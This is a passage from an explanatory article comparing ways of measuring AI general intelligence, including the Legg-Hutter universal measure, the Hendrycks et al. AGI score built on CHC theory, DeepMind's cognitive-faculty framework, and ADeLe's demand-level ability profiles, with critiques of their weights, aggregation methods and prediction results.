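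As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

The score also depends on an arbitrary choice. A program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice hardly matters, because one machine can imitate another with the help of a translation program, which adds only a fixed number of bits. But the weights double or halve with every bit, so even a 10-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Suppose there were only two environments, X and Y. Agent A gets full reward in X and none in Y, and agent B does the opposite:

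| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of X | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Length of Y | 6 bits | 3 bits |
| Score of A | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Score of B | 1/64 | 1/8 |

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be almost total. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. On another machine, 99.9% of the weight might go to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001. Any computer program, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the machine is chosen to suit it.

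These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say researchers should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found an accepted test of which machines are natural. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine using a short translation program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman largely agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already defined AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It scores progress towards AGI from 0% to 100%.

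They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallised ability with a three-level model by John Carroll. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analysis, grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. General intelligence, g, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones, such as remembering a string of digits. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. McGrew is also one of the authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out physical abilities and arranges the rest into ten groups worth 10% each:

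| Ability | Examples of what earns points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | top marks in US Advanced Placement exams, common-sense questions | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | questions about long documents, essays, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | word problems, competition algebra, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic puzzles, pattern puzzles, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
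| Working memory | recalling lists, sounds and images, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story, face or phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil in a minute, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognising and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing noisy speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
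| Speed | ten simple tasks, at least as fast as a well-educated adult | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Most points depend on reaching a threshold. "A Definition of AGI" tests induction with two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. The model takes them once as pictures and once as text. In each format, it gets no points below the 50th percentile of human scores, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th. A model can therefore gain a point by rising from the 49th percentile to the 50th, but gain nothing by rising from the 51st to the 89th.

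To get the four points for hallucinations, a model must have a hallucination rate under 5% on SimpleQA. The paper sets no minimum number of answers, so a model might pass by declining most of the questions.

The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't supply a complete set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and judge for themselves whether a model has mastered a task. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders could give the same model different totals. The paper reports no margin of error for its scores.

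A typical well-educated adult would probably not score 100%, because full marks require multivariate calculus and the ability to generate short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires. They don't report total scores for people, so it is hard to say how far GPT-5's 57% is below an ordinary graduate's score.

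In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The paper relates this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% with the provider adapter. But full marks for adaptation would add only one percentage point to the total score.

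### Why equal weights?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI and want the score to reward breadth. People who do well on tests of on-the-spot reasoning tend to do well on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the researchers say this need not be true of AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

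Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the paper divides up the abilities. Three of the ten are kinds of memory, and McGrew's list of 16 treats two of these, long-term storage and retrieval, as one ability. Merging those two would leave nine equally weighted abilities and raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. The weights are also unequal within each ability. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as induction, and adaptation is worth no more than moving a mouse pointer quickly.

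GPT-5's total depends partly on the weights chosen for the ten abilities. If each weight could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the total could range from about 44% to 71%. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well on every ability.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory for its measure of generality, but gives half the weight to cognitive abilities and half to sensorimotor ability. A model with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability would score only 50%.

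*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues for taking their list of abilities from an outside theory that they can't revise to suit their results. But it points out that they still had to decide how to adapt the human tests, what conditions to set for memory, and how to weight and combine the abilities.

### Ninety per cent with no memory

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of ability scores alongside the total.

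Other ways of combining the scores penalise such a gap more heavily. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Suppose System A has full marks for everything except memory storage, where it has none, and System B gets 60% of the marks for every ability:

| | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 60% | A |
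| Geometric mean | 0% | 60% | B |
| Lowest score | 0% | 60% | B |

The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If A's storage score rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63% and A would overtake B, although its memory would hardly have improved. A's lowest score, by contrast, would rise only to 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This analogy fits a model's lowest score better than the sum of its scores. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so the lowest score and the geometric mean would both be 0% for each model, hiding GPT-5's improvement in seven other abilities. The sum is therefore better for tracking progress, although the lowest score is more useful for finding a serious weakness.

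The choice doesn't affect the definition of AGI. No ability can earn more than ten points, even if a model far surpasses people at it, so a system needs full marks for all ten to reach 100%. Models that solve famous open problems in mathematics score no higher for mathematics than GPT-5, which already had full marks.

Some abilities can partly stand in for others. A model with a large working memory can reread an entire project instead of remembering it, and one with a search engine can look up facts that it can't recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context. That is plausible, but much depends on how well a model can keep notes. They test memory in a new session with external tools switched off, but they don't say whether the model's own saved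 notes count as a tool, which could change its score by up to ten points.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a structure based on the theory to language models' scores, they got impossible values. A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Counting the r's in "raspberry" tests a child's knowledge of letters, but a language model receives text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so it may miscount even if it reads well.

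Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent decades developing tests to isolate human abilities. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, a list of what such adults can do is a sensible place to start. The list can be useful even if the abilities don't correlate in machines as they do in people.

This is a good defence of the profile but a weaker defence of the total. Because people's abilities correlate, a person's total gives a fair idea of the separate scores. Someone who is excellent at mathematics can almost always remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so its total is a much poorer guide to what it can do.

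A checklist of human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack. Legg and Hutter avoided such a list because the abilities an agent needs are hard to specify and depend on its tasks. They regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including some that humans may not have.

### A profile with no total

Legg also co-wrote a Google DeepMind framework that reports abilities separately. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out processing speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately.

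The paper proposes giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. The paper proposes no overall score, and says a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks.

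Scoring above the median on all ten abilities is a high standard that a typical adult doesn't meet. If people's scores followed a bell curve and each pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests, only one person in eleven would meet it.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues also treat tools differently. They would test a whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a system that searches the web for a historical date isn't showing that it remembers the date. They say human participants should at least have the same tools.

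They also accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI and that AI systems may develop faculties humans lack. So far the framework has produced profiles of three invented systems but no scores for real ones. There are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create the evaluations the framework needs.

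## ADeLe: describing a model by a profile of abilities

ADeLe (short for Annotated Demand Levels) rates how much of each ability a question demands, then finds the level of demand at which a model begins to fail. Unlike Google DeepMind's framework, it has already produced ability profiles for 15 real models. The method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Nature* that first appeared as a 2025 preprint.

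### Rating the questions

The team wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and "mind modelling", which means working out what other people believe or want. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it). The team included volume because a benchmark maker can put ten simple additions into one question and require all ten answers to be right, which makes the question harder to get right without demanding more skill at arithmetic.

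Each rubric describes levels from 0, meaning that the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. In most knowledge rubrics, level 1 is primary-school material, level 3 is high-school material and level 5 requires graduate study. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. According to *ADeLe v1.0*, the project page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, about a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro. The rest include law-school admission puzzles, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems and questions about dates.

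### From answers to abilities

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers use only questions whose natural science rating is at least as high as each of their other ratings. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level and more of the easier ones.

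The same model got 62% of these questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would push this percentage below 40%, but the model's ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be unchanged. Other models' results don't affect the ability score either, whereas they can change a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

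Zhou and colleagues think factor studies disagree for a similar reason, since each study's result depends on the models and tests it includes. ADeLe avoids this problem by fixing its scales in advance, but as a result it can't discover how many abilities there are. It would give a model 18 scores even if a single ability lay behind everything the model did.

### Predicting success from a profile

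An invented example is the question "How many grams of table salt lower the freezing point of a litre of water by one degree?" A solver must know how dissolved salt affects freezing and do a short calculation, but doesn't have to think about anyone's beliefs. A rater might give the question 4 for natural science, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. A hard counting puzzle might get 0, 5 and 0 on the same scales.

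The paper's supplement includes a simple formula for turning such ratings into a prediction. For each scale, it uses the simplest item response formula, with the demand as the difficulty, and then combines the results, for example with a geometric mean. With only these three scales, and leaving out lucky guesses, it gives the following predictions for two imaginary models:

| | Natural science | Quantitative reasoning | Mind modelling | Salt question | Counting puzzle |
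|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's ability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 63% |
| Model B's ability | 2 | 6 | 4 | 48% | 86% |

Both models have an average ability of 4, so the average alone would predict no difference between them. The profiles predict that A will do better on the salt question and B on the puzzle. They also suggest that B might fail the salt question because its science knowledge is two levels too low.

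A 48% chance is somewhat too high for B, because its other abilities partly offset the missing knowledge in the calculation. With all 18 scales, one serious weakness would count for even less.

### What the benchmarks demand

Many benchmarks test more than their names suggest. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's reasoning test has the same problem. A model that does badly on either may reason well but lack knowledge or fail to pick out the relevant information.

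Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA all test reasoning about time, but their questions are too similar in difficulty to show how far a model's ability extends. Date Arithmetic and the questions from the GRE and GMAT admission tests make low demands on every scale. Most questions in the whole collection require no mind modelling or spatial reasoning.

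These differences may explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. The differences may also help explain why Desai and colleagues found so much variety among reasoning tests.

### Size and reasoning training

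The 15 models came from three families: OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama models, and small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Knowledge scores depended mainly on size, as they did on SimpleQA. The reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and mind modelling. Even DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model showed these gains. The mind-modelling result is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions. The reasoning models differed from the others in ways besides their reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

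Gains from size levelled off among the largest models. Nearly all of Llama's abilities rose only slightly between the 90-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, and the same happened between DeepSeek's 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. Zhou and colleagues say that percentages can hide such patterns because they saturate. But Llama's ordinary accuracy levelled off in much the same way, rising from 46.3% to 64.5% between the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions and only to 68.3% for the largest. Two families are too few to establish a general limit.

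### How good are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a random forest rather than the ability profiles. The forest combines many decision trees to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether a particular model will answer it correctly. They compared it with two methods that work from the question's text. One averages the embeddings of the question's words, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are used. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training for the task. A third baseline uses only GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

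The table gives each method's AUC, a measure of prediction quality where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What was new | 19 numbers | One difficulty rating | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.839 | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.704 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
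| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

(The supplement's captions seem to swap the last two rows for the difficulty rating, but the ADeLe figures they quote for comparison show which is which.)

Predictions based on the 19 numbers were as good as the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks and better on new tasks and benchmarks. Once the questions had ratings, training took four seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 12 for the two text-based methods.

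However, a single difficulty rating did almost as well on new benchmarks, where the full set of 19 numbers added only about 0.05 to the AUC. It added twice as much on familiar tasks, possibly because the pattern of 19 numbers helps identify which task a question comes from. Six of the numbers alone did nearly as well as all 19, with an AUC of 0.742 on new benchmarks. These results suggest that much of the predictable variation comes from how hard a question is overall, and less from the mix of abilities it requires.

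Predictions based on atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities, reached an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. The formula based on ability profiles did about as well, with 0.738 for the version in the example and 0.757 for the best version. The profiles therefore have some predictive value, but the main results are not direct evidence for them.

Predictions for reasoning models also worsened the most on new benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models, since o1 got 84% of the whole set right. The weaker predictions are a serious limitation because the leading models are now reasoning models.

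Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. This figure appears to be the AUC for new questions from familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. AUC is different from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

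### Can the ratings be trusted?

The scales come partly from human psychology, which may not describe machines well. The researchers also drew on studies of animals and AI, and left out abilities such as working memory and processing speed, which they considered less informative about machines. The predictions give some support to their choice of scales. When they used Bloom's taxonomy instead, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels from recall to evaluation, the AUC on familiar tasks was only 0.66.

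It is less certain what the levels mean. In principle, a group of 100 people should have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 2 question, and a group of 1,000 should have the same chance for a level 3 question. That implies only about 3% of people can answer a level 2 question. But level 2 in most knowledge rubrics is middle-school material, which many more people have presumably learned. A follow-up project, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), tries to recalibrate the levels to the world's population using results from human tests.

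A second objection is that a language model, GPT-4o, supplied the ratings. As a check, five people agreed on ratings for 900 cases, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement among the five before they settled their differences averaged 0.83. GPT-4o was also the model whose successes were easiest to predict among the 15 tested. This remained true when DeepSeek-V3 or a small Llama model did the rating, which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't the most predictable merely because its ratings reflected its own strengths and weaknesses.

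Raters do not agree on every rubric, though. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied the same approach to a different list of 18 abilities and had two language models rate about 19,500 questions. The models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention and for remembering to do something later (rank correlations of at most 0.09), so the researchers dropped those two abilities. The correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

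The scales also overlap, though Zhou and colleagues report mostly low or moderate correlations between ratings, with only two above 0.8. Prunty and colleagues found stronger overlap on their questions, because a hard question tends to require many abilities. They merged the 16 remaining abilities into eight because, when two demands always rise together, it is impossible to tell from a wrong answer which ability the model lacked. These correlations are between the questions' demands, so a better selection of questions could reduce them without any change in how the models' abilities are related.

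### Uneven profiles and newer models

In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which did not develop ADeLe, identifies a flaw in how the method calculates abilities. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal science (such as mathematics) and level 3 in natural science, and a model's abilities in these are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because it knows too little natural science. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal science, where the demand is higher, and ignores the question when it estimates the model's natural science ability. The method can therefore make a model's abilities look more even than they are, although a profile should be most useful for models with uneven abilities.

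The analysis covers 21 models, six more than the original paper, but still none of Anthropic's Claude models. It finds steady improvement on every scale, and at least one model has now passed level 5 on each. The scales can be extended upwards, but no question in the current collection is rated above 5, so scores beyond that are extrapolations. They also depend on the curve's built-in assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, an artificial point that carries half the total weight in the calculation.

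The original 15 models are now old, but the ratings can be reused. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to select small sets of test questions that stand in for larger ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to predict when a model will fail. Prunty and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, combined their own version of the profiles with a survey of 410 employees about which abilities their work requires. They used the combination to score how well a model suits a task, and the score is meant for choosing which tasks to try with AI.

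They profiled six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, and found that all six had similar strengths (knowledge, language and social understanding) and weaknesses (planning and reasoning about objects). Some of this pattern may come from the rubrics, because level 4 on one scale isn't necessarily as demanding as level 4 on another. Comparing models on a single scale avoids this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next-best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. Their average scores across all eight abilities were much closer, at 3.70 and 3.38.
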